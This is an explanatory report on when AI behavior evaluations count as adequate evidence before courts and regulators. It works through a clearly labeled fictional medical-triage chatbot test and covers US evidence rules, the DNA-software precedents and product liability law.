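# What counts as adequate evidence that an AI model's behavior was tested

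## What a behavior test records and what it means to accept it as evidence

In an evaluation of an AI model, a tester gives the model a planned set of inputs, and each response is recorded and scored. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use evaluations to find out how often a model does something unwanted, such as giving dangerous medical advice. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat the results as the main empirical basis for their decisions. The results can also come before a court, when somebody sues over an injury, or an assessor who checks products against European Union law. Regulators, courts and assessors must each decide what the results can be used for, and they follow different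 rules.

None of them can rely on a settled method. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide to automated evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

### An invented test record

The following record is fictional and is not based on any real company or product. Its purpose is to compare the standards on the same facts.

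A company sells a chatbot that tells users whether to seek urgent care. Before release, its own staff run 520 conversations with it. In each one, a staff member sends one message describing symptoms that call for urgent care, and the chatbot responds once. A second language model marks the response as dangerous if it tells the user to wait or to manage the symptoms at home. It marks none of the 520 responses as dangerous. The company files the responses and marks along with the model version, the settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). The file contains no second response to any message, no human check of the scoring model and no account of how staff came up with the messages.

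This is the example test record. It is also a clean result, meaning an evaluation in which the scorer recorded no failure.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of a real product of this kind, OpenAI's consumer health tool ChatGPT Health. Researchers from outside OpenAI wrote 60 clinical scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, varying such things as the patient's race or lack of insurance, for 960 interactions in all. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each scenario in advance. The tool recommended less urgent care than was warranted in more than half of the cases that the physicians considered emergencies. The invented company's test had neither outside researchers nor correct answers set in advance by physicians.

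### From one message to a claim

In one of the 520 messages, a user writes that their chest has felt tight since lunch and that the pain has spread to their left arm.

This message goes to a particular configuration of the chatbot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, lists what evaluators should record about that configuration in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The list includes the model version, the provider that serves the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the settings for generating and scoring responses. The provider matters because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The guide mainly concerns tests of what a model can do and excludes tests of how likely it is to behave in some way, but its advice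 on record-keeping applies well enough to both. If the company rewrites the system prompt a week after the test, the record describes a configuration that users will never encounter, and somebody has to argue that the difference is harmless.

The response depends partly on chance. A language model builds text a small piece at a time, computing a probability for every candidate piece at each step, and the software draws one. A different draw early in the answer can change the rest of it. Testers call such a system stochastic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software take the most likely piece every time, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, in part because providers process requests in batches. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for comparing evaluations, notes that under ordinary sampling the scores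 from two runs of a single model can differ by more than the published scores of two competing models. The example test record has only one response to the chest-pain message, so if the chatbot gives dangerous advice one time in ten, that response will look fine nine times in ten.

Somebody, or some model, then has to turn a paragraph of prose into a mark. The International Network recommends checking a scoring model against human judgments on a representative sample, and the health-triage literature gives a good reason to. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, took the 60 scenarios from the ChatGPT Health study and ran them through six other models while changing the format of question and answer. Four of the scenarios were unambiguous emergencies. On those four the models under-triaged

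- 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt, which demanded one of four letters;
- 50% of the time when the message was in a patient's own words and the model answered in prose;
- 21% of the time with the same patient-style message and a one-letter answer.

The 50% figure depends on which answers counted as failures. Two scoring models mapped each prose answer onto the four-point scale, and every label that counted as under-triage was "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Yet in the two cases that produced most of these labels, the responses advised the patient to get care the same day, and in one of them to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading came back high. If the researchers had counted only answers less urgent than "24–48 hours" as failures, the same responses would have produced none. Whether the invented company's scoring model would treat "see a doctor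 tomorrow" as telling the user to wait depends on how it interprets one word in its instructions.

Each format drew fresh responses, so the differences mix changes in the advice with changes in the scoring, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also covers only four scenarios and two diagnoses. A tester can't correct for format with a fixed adjustment, because its effect varies by model. In a companion experiment on an asthma case, one OpenAI model chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it wrote prose, while two Anthropic models each chose it in all 25 runs in both formats.

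Kaur concludes that a harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting responses, the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind and the way they sampled. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. In this report, "failure rate" therefore means the probability that one trial, under stated conditions and scoring, produces the unwanted behavior.

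Counting can also go wrong. Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, an earlier model, reported a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four out of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the description doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore tell how many prompts produced harmful responses, but not how often a user would receive one. Kaur thinks a claim about deployment concerns that frequency. The example test record avoids this problem because it has one response per message.

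Finally, the company wants to use "no dangerous advice in 520 conversations" to make a claim about future users. Kaur says this inference requires enough trials to tell a real difference from chance, test inputs that represent actual use, and some reason to think that good behavior extends beyond the particular messages in the test. A calculation can address only the first requirement (zero failures in 520 independent trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about one in 174). All 520 messages also described urgent symptoms, so a chatbot that sent every user with a cold to the emergency department would have produced the same result, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

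### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

Suppose a user follows the chatbot's advice to stay at home, has a heart attack and sues in a US court. The company offers the example test record in its defense. Lawyers would ask three separate questions about the record.

Evidence is admissible if the court will let it be heard. Under federal Rule 402, which Justia's *Rule 401* also reproduces, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule provides otherwise. One such rule governs expert witnesses, and the company will probably need an expert to explain its test. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the proponent, the party that offers the evidence, must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Lawyers call this "more likely than not" standard the preponderance of the evidence.

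Weight is how much the evidence persuades the judge or jury once it is admitted. The plaintiff's lawyer can ask the company's expert why nobody checked the scoring model, or call another expert who has sent each of the 520 messages ten times. Minnesota's rule on preliminary questions expressly lets parties present evidence about weight and credibility to the jury. A judge can admit the test without finding that it is correct. The committee note to the U.S. Code text quotes an appeals court as saying that a proponent must show that an expert's opinion is reliable, which is a lower standard than showing that it is correct.

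Courts have disagreed about where admissibility ends and weight begins. Daniel Capra, reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that many courts treated the sufficiency of the factual basis as a question of weight, though the rule had made it a condition of admission. If a judge makes that mistake with the example test record, the jury hears about the 520 conversations and must decide whether they were enough.

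Evidence is sufficient if, taken together, it meets the burden of proof, the duty to prove a point to a required standard. In an ordinary US civil suit, the plaintiff carries that burden and must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. The company must justify admitting its own test, but it does not have to prove that the chatbot is safe. If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, the plaintiff loses. A fairly modest test record might therefore be enough for the company, because it only has to keep the plaintiff from meeting that standard.

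The company loses this advantage when it goes before a regulator. It is asking for permission to sell, so it has the burden of proof, and it fails if the reviewer finds the evidence evenly balanced.

### Why a regulator has no admissibility rule

A product regulator has no rule of admissibility like a court's, and the reasons for the court's rule suggest why. According to the committee note that Capra quotes, judges act as gatekeepers because jurors may lack the specialized knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods or to notice when a conclusion goes further than the methods allow. A regulator employs reviewers who have that knowledge. Timing probably matters too, since a trial moves toward one verdict on the evidence the parties have brought, while a review can pause for the company to run another test.

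So the regulator has other tools. It can refuse to begin reviewing a file that lacks required parts. It can ask for more evidence. For the example test record, it might want physicians to rescore a sample of the responses. Or it can review the whole file, accept that the 520 conversations took place as described, and still reject the company's conclusion. Refusing a file is the closest of these to a court's exclusion of evidence, though refusal usually depends on whether the file is complete.

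This holds for product review but not for everything agencies do. The US Department of Labor, for example, has evidence rules for its formal hearings, and its rule on preliminary questions closely resembles the courts' version (FindLaw, *Preliminary questions*).

The decision-makers also want the record for different purposes. A court in an injury case asks whether the product was defective or its maker was careless. A medical device regulator asks whether the device is safe and effective for its intended use. An assessor under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, asks whether the system meets the listed requirements.

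### Tests run, tests adequate, model safe

A company that says "We tested the chatbot and it is safe" is making three claims: that it ran tests, that the tests were adequate, and that the model is safe. Each claim needs different evidence, but people easily mistake one for another.

Showing that tests were run requires complete logs of messages, responses and marks, with dates and version numbers. Institutions often ask for nothing more. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the rules and guidance on AI tools in the New York court system and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates, and substitute training, checklists and human review. Approval by the court system's technology division means that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A signed test plan for the symptom chatbot would likewise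 show only that somebody followed a procedure.

Whether a test record is adequate evidence depends on the claim it has to support. If the 520 messages resemble what real users write and the scoring model works, the example record is good evidence that the chatbot doesn't give dangerous advice in as many as one in twenty urgent conversations. It is almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000, because by Kaur's figures a model that fails at that rate would pass all 520 independent trials about 95% of the time.

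No test can determine whether a failure rate of one in 10,000 would be acceptable. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. If one in a hundred of them had an emergency, that failure rate would mean dangerous advice to 40 people a day. Calling a model safe requires judging how much harm is tolerable, as well as measuring how often the model fails. A witness who goes from "no failures recorded" to "does not fail" skips that judgment and ignores the uncertainty in the measurement. Capra describes forensic experts making a similar leap when they claimed a "zero rate of error" that their methods could not support.

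One claim can also be true without the other, sometimes to the company's benefit. A chatbot may be safe even if nobody tested it properly, and it may harm somebody even if its maker tested it with great care. In the heart-attack lawsuit, an allegation of carelessness would put the adequacy of the company's testing directly at issue. An allegation of defect would be about the chatbot itself, and the 520 conversations would be one piece of evidence about it.

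## When a US court will hear evidence about model tests

A judge must decide whether a jury may hear about the 520 conversations. Rule 104(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives judges that decision and frees them from the evidence rules, except those on privilege, while they make it. The judge can therefore read the company's whole file, including parts that the jury will never see. Rule 104(a) doesn't state how convincing the company's showing must be, but the Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the standard is a preponderance of the evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a proposal to write that standard into the rule. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. It voted unanimously in May 2026 to seek public comment on the proposal.

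### Rule 702, requirement by requirement

Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, has had the standard in its text since December 1, 2023. Courts had been getting it wrong, according to a committee memorandum quoted in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*, because judges had to find it in case law, and *Daubert*, the leading Supreme Court decision on expert evidence, mentions it only in a footnote. The 2023 amendment also changed the last of the rule's four lettered requirements. As Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* explains, the company must now show that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of the method to the facts. The older text required only that the expert had applied the method reliably. This matters for model tests because an expert can run a sound test and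 then overstate the result.

The rule first requires the witness to be qualified by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", in the words of the U.S. Code. An engineer who runs evaluations for a living can explain the settings and the sampling. But whether "see a doctor tomorrow" is dangerous advice for somebody with a tight chest is a medical question, so the company in the heart-attack lawsuit may also need a physician.

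Under requirement (a), the expert's knowledge must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute. If the plaintiff talked with the chatbot for half an hour and mentioned the arm pain near the end, testimony about tests that used one-message conversations helps the jury much less.

Requirement (b), as quoted in Trial Magazine (2025), is that the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data". Whether 520 responses are sufficient depends on the opinion offered. They could support the opinion that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to fewer than one in 100 urgent messages like these, if the trials are independent and the scoring is right. Staff wrote no messages from users whose symptoms sound mild, so the responses can't support any opinion about those users.

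The expert probably didn't run the test, and Rule 703 allows for that. It lets experts rely on material the court would not otherwise admit, if other experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. The plaintiff's lawyer would ask whether other evaluators rely on scores from a grading model that nobody has checked.

That is also the main difficulty under requirement (c), reliable principles and methods. Sending planned messages to a chatbot and counting the bad responses is a sensible way to estimate how often it fails, but the count is only as accurate as the scoring model. Having a physician review a few hundred responses would help the company more than running another 5,000 conversations.

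Requirement (d) limits what the expert can conclude. A judge could admit the statement "The scorer marked none of 520 responses as dangerous", which describes the record accurately, but exclude "The chatbot does not tell people with heart attacks to stay at home", which goes well beyond it. That seems the most likely outcome for the example test record if the company can show that its scoring works. If it can't, the judge has good grounds to exclude the expert's estimate altogether.

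### The Daubert factors

Rule 702 doesn't define "reliable", so judges take their criteria mostly from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Supreme Court named five considerations in that case: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The Court said the inquiry was flexible and the list was not a definitive checklist. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it extended judges' duty to screen expert testimony for reliability to experts who aren't scientists, so the duty covers expert testimony about AI evaluation whether or not the field counts as a science.

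The company's evidence is strongest on testability, because its file lets another expert resend the same messages and check whether the result holds. Nobody has done so yet, and courts applying *Daubert* also consider whether anyone has.

The *Daubert* factor on error rate concerns the technique, which here is the test, so the relevant figure is how often the scoring model misses a dangerous response or flags a harmless one. The company never measured this. Its expert may want to give the known error rate as zero in 520, but that would be a mistake, because that number estimates how often the chatbot fails. If the scorer catches only half of the dangerous responses, the clean result is compatible with a chatbot failure rate of about one in 87, twice the one in 174 that applies to a perfect scorer. If it catches none of them, the 520 marks are no evidence of how often the chatbot fails.

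The remaining factors don't help the company much. It never published the test or sent it to outside reviewers. Evaluations have no settled standards yet, so neither side can point to one that the company followed or broke. AI developers widely accept evaluations in general, but the International Network's advice on checking scoring models suggests that specialists do not generally accept unchecked scoring models.

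A factor added later favors the company. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court asked whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. The company ran its 520 conversations before release, when it faced no lawsuit, but it still had a commercial reason to prefer a favorable result.

### California's two tests

Many of the pending suits over chatbots are in California state courts, which don't follow *Daubert*. They apply two tests of their own.

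California's general test for expert opinions comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental-implant company claimed that the university had botched a clinical trial of its implant. Its expert compared the company with the industry's leaders and estimated the lost profits at anywhere from about $200 million to over $1 billion. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude that opinion. Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it rests on material of a type that experts can't reasonably rely on, if the material doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge may not choose between competing opinions that pass this test. If an expert drew conclusions about all users' experience from 520 messages invented by staff, the opinion would be open to exclusion on the second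 ground, since nothing in the file connects those messages to all users' experience.

*People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about identifying speakers from voiceprints, adds a stricter test for new scientific techniques. The party offering the evidence must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique, that the witness is qualified, and that the people who used the technique followed correct procedures in that case. In *People v. Leahy* (1994), the California Supreme Court kept this test after *Daubert*, and *Sargon* left it in place.

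*Kelly* may cover some AI evaluations. It applies to techniques that are new to science and to the law, and California courts have worried most about those that look to jurors like sources of definitive truth. Counting chatbot responses is hardly such a technique, but using a language model that rates medical advice safe 520 times in a row comes closer. Courts in other states that use a general-acceptance test have so far been unreceptive to AI-generated evidence. Material compiled by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) describes two cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which state courts found no evidence that it was generally accepted. Neither case involved a safety evaluation, and a California judge could distinguish both. Still, a company that wants to use model-scored tests in California should expect to argue about *Kelly*.

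### Who offers the evidence, and through whom

The plaintiff can also hire an expert to run the chatbot again. Suppose that expert sends each of the 520 messages ten times and finds 26 dangerous responses among the 5,200, or one in 200. This doesn't contradict the company's earlier evaluation, which found none. If failures are spread evenly over the messages, a chatbot that fails an average of once in 200 trials will produce no dangerous responses in 520 trials about 7% of the time. A judge could admit both results and leave the jury to weigh them.

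Rule 702 applies to both sides' experts, but the likely objections to the plaintiff's expert differ. The company will argue that the expert tested a different version of the chatbot or left out the original system prompt. If the company has withdrawn the version the plaintiff used, the expert may be unable to test it without the company's cooperation. The company will also want to see every run, because an expert who tried 50,000 messages and reported only the worst 5,200 would not show how the chatbot usually behaves. It may also object that the expert, unlike the company, ran the tests only for the lawsuit.

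A party can also offer AI output without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin thinks no evidence rule squarely prevents this. Rule 702 covers expert testimony, which the officer isn't giving, and the rule against hearsay (secondhand statements) covers statements by people, not ChatGPT's output.

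The rules on authenticity do little to fill the gap. They require a party to show that an item is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it produces an accurate result, and Rule 902(13) lets a party use a written certification instead of a live witness. The threshold under both rules is low. A party ordinarily needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. According to the committee's note to Rule 902(13), the other side can still object that the certified information is unreliable.

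The example test record could raise this problem. Suppose the company certifies its log files and then calls the employee who ran the scoring program, who testifies that it rated none of the 520 responses dangerous. A physician who had read all the responses and testified that none was dangerous would be giving an expert opinion. Here the opinion came from a model, and the employee who repeats it may not know whether the model is any good. The chatbot's responses are different because the company offers them only to show what its product wrote, not to prove that the medical advice in them is true.

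### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 covers only AI output that a party offers without an expert, so Rule 702 would still govern the testimony of the two experts above.

According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. The draft applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" and exempted "simple scientific instruments". Furman counts 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it subject to revisions and 27 opposed it.

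Much of the criticism concerned the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated" covers technologies unrelated to AI. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently and noted that the draft's examples of simple instruments included a mercury thermometer, which isn't a machine (AAJ, 2026). The American Bar Association opposed the rule itself as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers argued in favor of the rule that, without it, parties could use AI to get around the safeguards that apply to human experts (ACTL, *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

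People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee that it had not come up in court and that trial judges could handle it with their existing powers. One witness searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026). Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing such evidence. In their example, software that extracts a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that then infers relationships from those contents does. I think most trial lawyers would give the defenders' report more weight than the failed search, because a search of published opinions misses evidence that nobody challenged.

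In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts and preferred the middle one. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements and would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof.

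A draft note to the rule lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs, including the training data, are good enough for the use at hand;
- whether anybody has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
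- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works.

If the company offered the scoring model's marks through its employee, the evidence would do badly on this list. The company's logs help with the third item, but it has no validation or independent evaluation, and the file doesn't explain why the model rates one response dangerous and another safe. According to the note, when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the method unreliable unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it has a low error rate.

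The committee decided to present the redraft to technologists and practicing lawyers at a conference scheduled for that October, together with a separate draft on deepfakes, rather than send it out for a second round of comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest effective date more than three years away. The project's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid worries about the burden on litigators and about how to define AI. Bellin has proposed expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, which would require a judge to exclude the officer's account of ChatGPT's conclusion unless an exception applied. For now Rule 707 has no legal force, so a judge has to apply the existing rules when an employee presents the company's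 520 marks.

### Whether validation tests could replace an expert

The words "ordinarily" and "exceptional circumstances" came out of a dispute over whether to require an expert in every case. Some commenters wanted that requirement. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could show, without an expert, that an AI system is reliable, and that systems might eventually validate themselves, which would make an expert-only rule obsolete. Courts already accept the output of some software without expert testimony. For example, judges take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps.

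The argument for always requiring an expert rests mostly on cross-examination. A lawyer can ask an expert, but not a printed study, why the validation left out a certain kind of patient, and can follow up on an evasive answer. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that works on civil litigation rules, asked the October conference to consider whether anybody can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert present. Even under the committee's preferred draft, the expert who satisfies the judge before trial need not appear before the jury. One of the rejected redrafts would have required an expert at trial as well, but that would have made Rule 707 nearly identical to Rule 702.

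In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tentatively endorsed a jury instruction as a partial remedy, modeled on the instructions judges may give about expert testimony. The May redraft suggests telling jurors that machine output is subject to error and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

For language models, the argument for requiring an expert is currently stronger than the argument against it. A validation study shows how a system performed under the study's conditions, and someone then has to argue that those conditions match the case. That is trivial for Google Maps, but for the company's scoring model it means explaining which instructions the model received, how it scores advice to see a doctor within a day or two, and whether the validation included such responses. A judge could hardly settle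 these points from a table of results.

### What courts did with DNA software

Judges have already dealt with software that relies on chance, belongs to a private company and gives answers that a jury can't check. Crime laboratories often find DNA from several people on one object, and probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly such a mixture points to a particular person. The two best-known programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, start with a possible set of genetic profiles and proportions, calculate how well it fits the measured signal, change it at random and repeat this many thousands of times. They then report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the suspect contributed DNA divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same data give slightly different ratios.

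US courts have often admitted the results of software that analyzes DNA mixtures. They have relied heavily on validation studies, in which laboratories mix DNA from known people and check what the software reports. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the available studies and considered the method established only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Developers and users of STRmix, one of these programs, responded in 2018 with results from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people.

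*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how a court used such studies. Police had found a gun with DNA from three people on it, and STRmix attributed about 7% of the DNA to the defendant, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result. The Sixth Circuit considered each *Daubert* factor and reversed, despite the randomness in the program's method. Scientists had tested the program on known mixtures and published more than 50 peer-reviewed articles about it. In one study, it correctly excluded 99.1% of some 300,000 people known not to have contributed DNA.

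A program's general reputation isn't always enough, though. In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York trial judge excluded a STRmix result because the laboratory hadn't validated the program on its own equipment and procedures.

Access to source code has been disputed separately from admissibility, which was the issue in *Gissantaner*. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered what a defendant needs to challenge the software, and ordered the prosecution to give the defense TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. TrueAllele's developer had objected that the code was a trade secret and that its roughly 170,000 lines would take a reviewer years to read. The court gave more weight to errors found in other genotyping programs, including a coding fault in STRmix that affected 60 criminal cases in Australia.

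NIST published a draft review of the field in the same year. It concluded that, although laboratories had run many validation tests, too little data was public for outsiders to assess independently how reliable these methods are. The scientific question was therefore still open after dozens of courts had admitted the methods. Two validated programs can also differ widely on the same sample. The legal scholar William Thompson reported in 2023 on a federal case in which both programs favored the conclusion that a person had not contributed to the sample, STRmix by a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele by a ratio of at least 1.2 million.

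In the example test record, the scoring model corresponds to STRmix, the measuring instrument, while the chatbot is closer to the DNA sample, the thing being measured. The company can validate the scorer in much the same way as STRmix. It could have physicians label several hundred responses as dangerous or acceptable, including plenty of borderline ones, and report how often the scorer agrees. *Hillary* suggests that the company should do this with its own instructions and its own kind of messages, rather than rely on someone else's study of the same model.

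This approach carries over much less well to the chatbot. Genotyping software answers one narrow question, and an experimenter who has mixed the sample knows the right answer. A few quantities, such as the number of contributors and the amount of DNA from each, account for most of what makes a mixture hard to interpret, so a laboratory can test across their range and state the limits of its validation. Nobody has a comparable list for conversations about symptoms. Users vary in what they mention, what they leave out, how they phrase it and how long they keep talking, and physicians sometimes disagree about the right advice. An error rate from 2,825 mixtures applies to later mixtures of the same kinds, but it's much harder to say which later conversations are of the same kind as the company's 520.

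Source code also matters less for a language model than for TrueAllele, where a defense expert can find a faulty line by reading the code. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set in training, and reading the program that runs them reveals little about how the model will answer a message about chest pain. The nearest equivalent to what the defendant won in *Pickett* would be permission for the plaintiff's expert to run the version of the chatbot the plaintiff used, with the same system prompt and settings, as many times as needed.

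## How product liability law judges whether testing was enough

If the judge lets the jury hear about the 520 conversations, the jury then has to decide whether the company owes the user anything. The quality of the test matters more for some legal claims than for others. Product liability, the law on injuries from products, is mostly state law in the US. An injured user can usually sue on three grounds: the company was careless (negligence), the product's design was defective, or the company failed to warn of a danger. Lawyers tend to plead all three together.

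### A duty to test, but usually no claim for failing to test

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an early asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert in their field and said they must test their products as thoroughly as the dangers warrant. By that standard, a chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital needs more testing than one that suggests recipes.

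Yet a user normally can't win by proving only that the company tested too little. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a suit over breast implants, a California appeals court refused to recognize an independent duty to run long-term tests when nobody knew what those tests would have found. Skipping a test doesn't injure anybody by itself, so the user has to prove causation by showing that a proper test would have found the problem, that the company would then have changed the chatbot or warned people, and that the change or warning would have kept this user from staying at home.

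In the heart-attack lawsuit, the plaintiff's expert found 26 dangerous responses in 5,200 trials. That finding could help with the first step, because the company could have run the same trials before release. The next step depends on what the company would have done about a failure rate of one in 200. If its managers testify that they would have released the chatbot anyway, they weaken the argument that better testing would have helped, but they give the plaintiff a much stronger case that the company was reckless.

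### What a reasonable maker would have tested

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable maker would have taken. Judges sometimes explain it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

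For a precaution that removes only part of the risk, the right-hand side should be the harm that the precaution would prevent.

One precaution would be to send every message ten times and have a physician check some of the responses. Nine more runs of 520 messages would produce 4,680 responses, which would cost about $47 at one cent each. A physician who reads one response a minute would get through 500 in a little over eight hours. Suppose that 100,000 users a year describe an emergency to the chatbot, that it gives dangerous advice to one in 200 of them, and that one in 100 of those 500 people suffers a serious injury as a result. That makes five serious injuries a year. These figures are invented, but they would have to be off by a factor of thousands before the extra testing looked too expensive.

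Evidence that other developers test their chatbots the same way helps the company's defense but doesn't settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though few tug lines supplied them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Only some gaps in the example test record would count against the company. The company sent each test message only once, which matters if the user received the bad advice in response to a single message. If the advice came after half an hour of conversation, repeating single messages might never have revealed the problem, and the plaintiff would have to argue that a reasonable maker also tests long conversations.

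### Design defects and strict liability

A careful company can still be liable for a defective design. The California Supreme Court adopted strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of US law, applies it even where the seller "has exercised all possible care". Courts have justified the rule partly by arguing that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, while an injured person can't. Under this rule the jury judges the product rather than the company's conduct, so a company could lose even if physicians had checked half a million test conversations.

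States use two main tests for a defective design, and some use both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience. A chatbot telling somebody with chest pain and a sore arm to wait at home looks like such a case. The company would answer that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, and that a jury can't say how many are too many without technical evidence. If the judge rejects that argument, the 520 conversations will do little to help the company's defense, because ordinary users form their expectations without seeing its test files.

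The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and in many states the plaintiff must also show that a reasonable alternative design was available. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that language models may not fit the usual analysis, because no specific piece of programming produces a specific output. It quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses some words over others.

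A plaintiff may not need to know. The expert could run the same 520 messages, ten times each, through the chatbot with one line added to its system prompt, telling it to send anyone with chest pain to an emergency department. If the number of dangerous responses fell from 26 to two, that would be good evidence of a safer alternative, whatever was going on inside the model. The company would then ask how many people with heartburn the new version sends to hospital, and that is a fair question under a test that counts benefits. Neither side could answer it from these messages, because they all describe emergencies.

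California makes the risk-utility test harder for companies to pass. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The company therefore nearly has to prove that its chatbot is safe. A test that found no failures is weak evidence of safety if its result is also consistent with dangerous advice in one of every 174 urgent conversations.

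### Failure to warn

Testing matters more to a failure-to-warn claim than to a design claim, because a company has to warn of dangers it knew or could have known about. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that even strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the manufacturer sold the product.

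The clean result supports the company's statement that it didn't know of any dangerous advice, but it is weaker evidence that the company couldn't have known. Any competitor that read the ChatGPT Health study before releasing its own product would have learned that a similar product often recommended less urgent care than patients needed. A company also can't protect itself by refusing to look, since the law holds it to what experts in its field could have discovered. This partly answers the worry that liability discourages testing. Thorough testing does create records that a plaintiff can use to prove knowledge, but a company that tests little may be liable for the same risk and have less evidence to defend itself.

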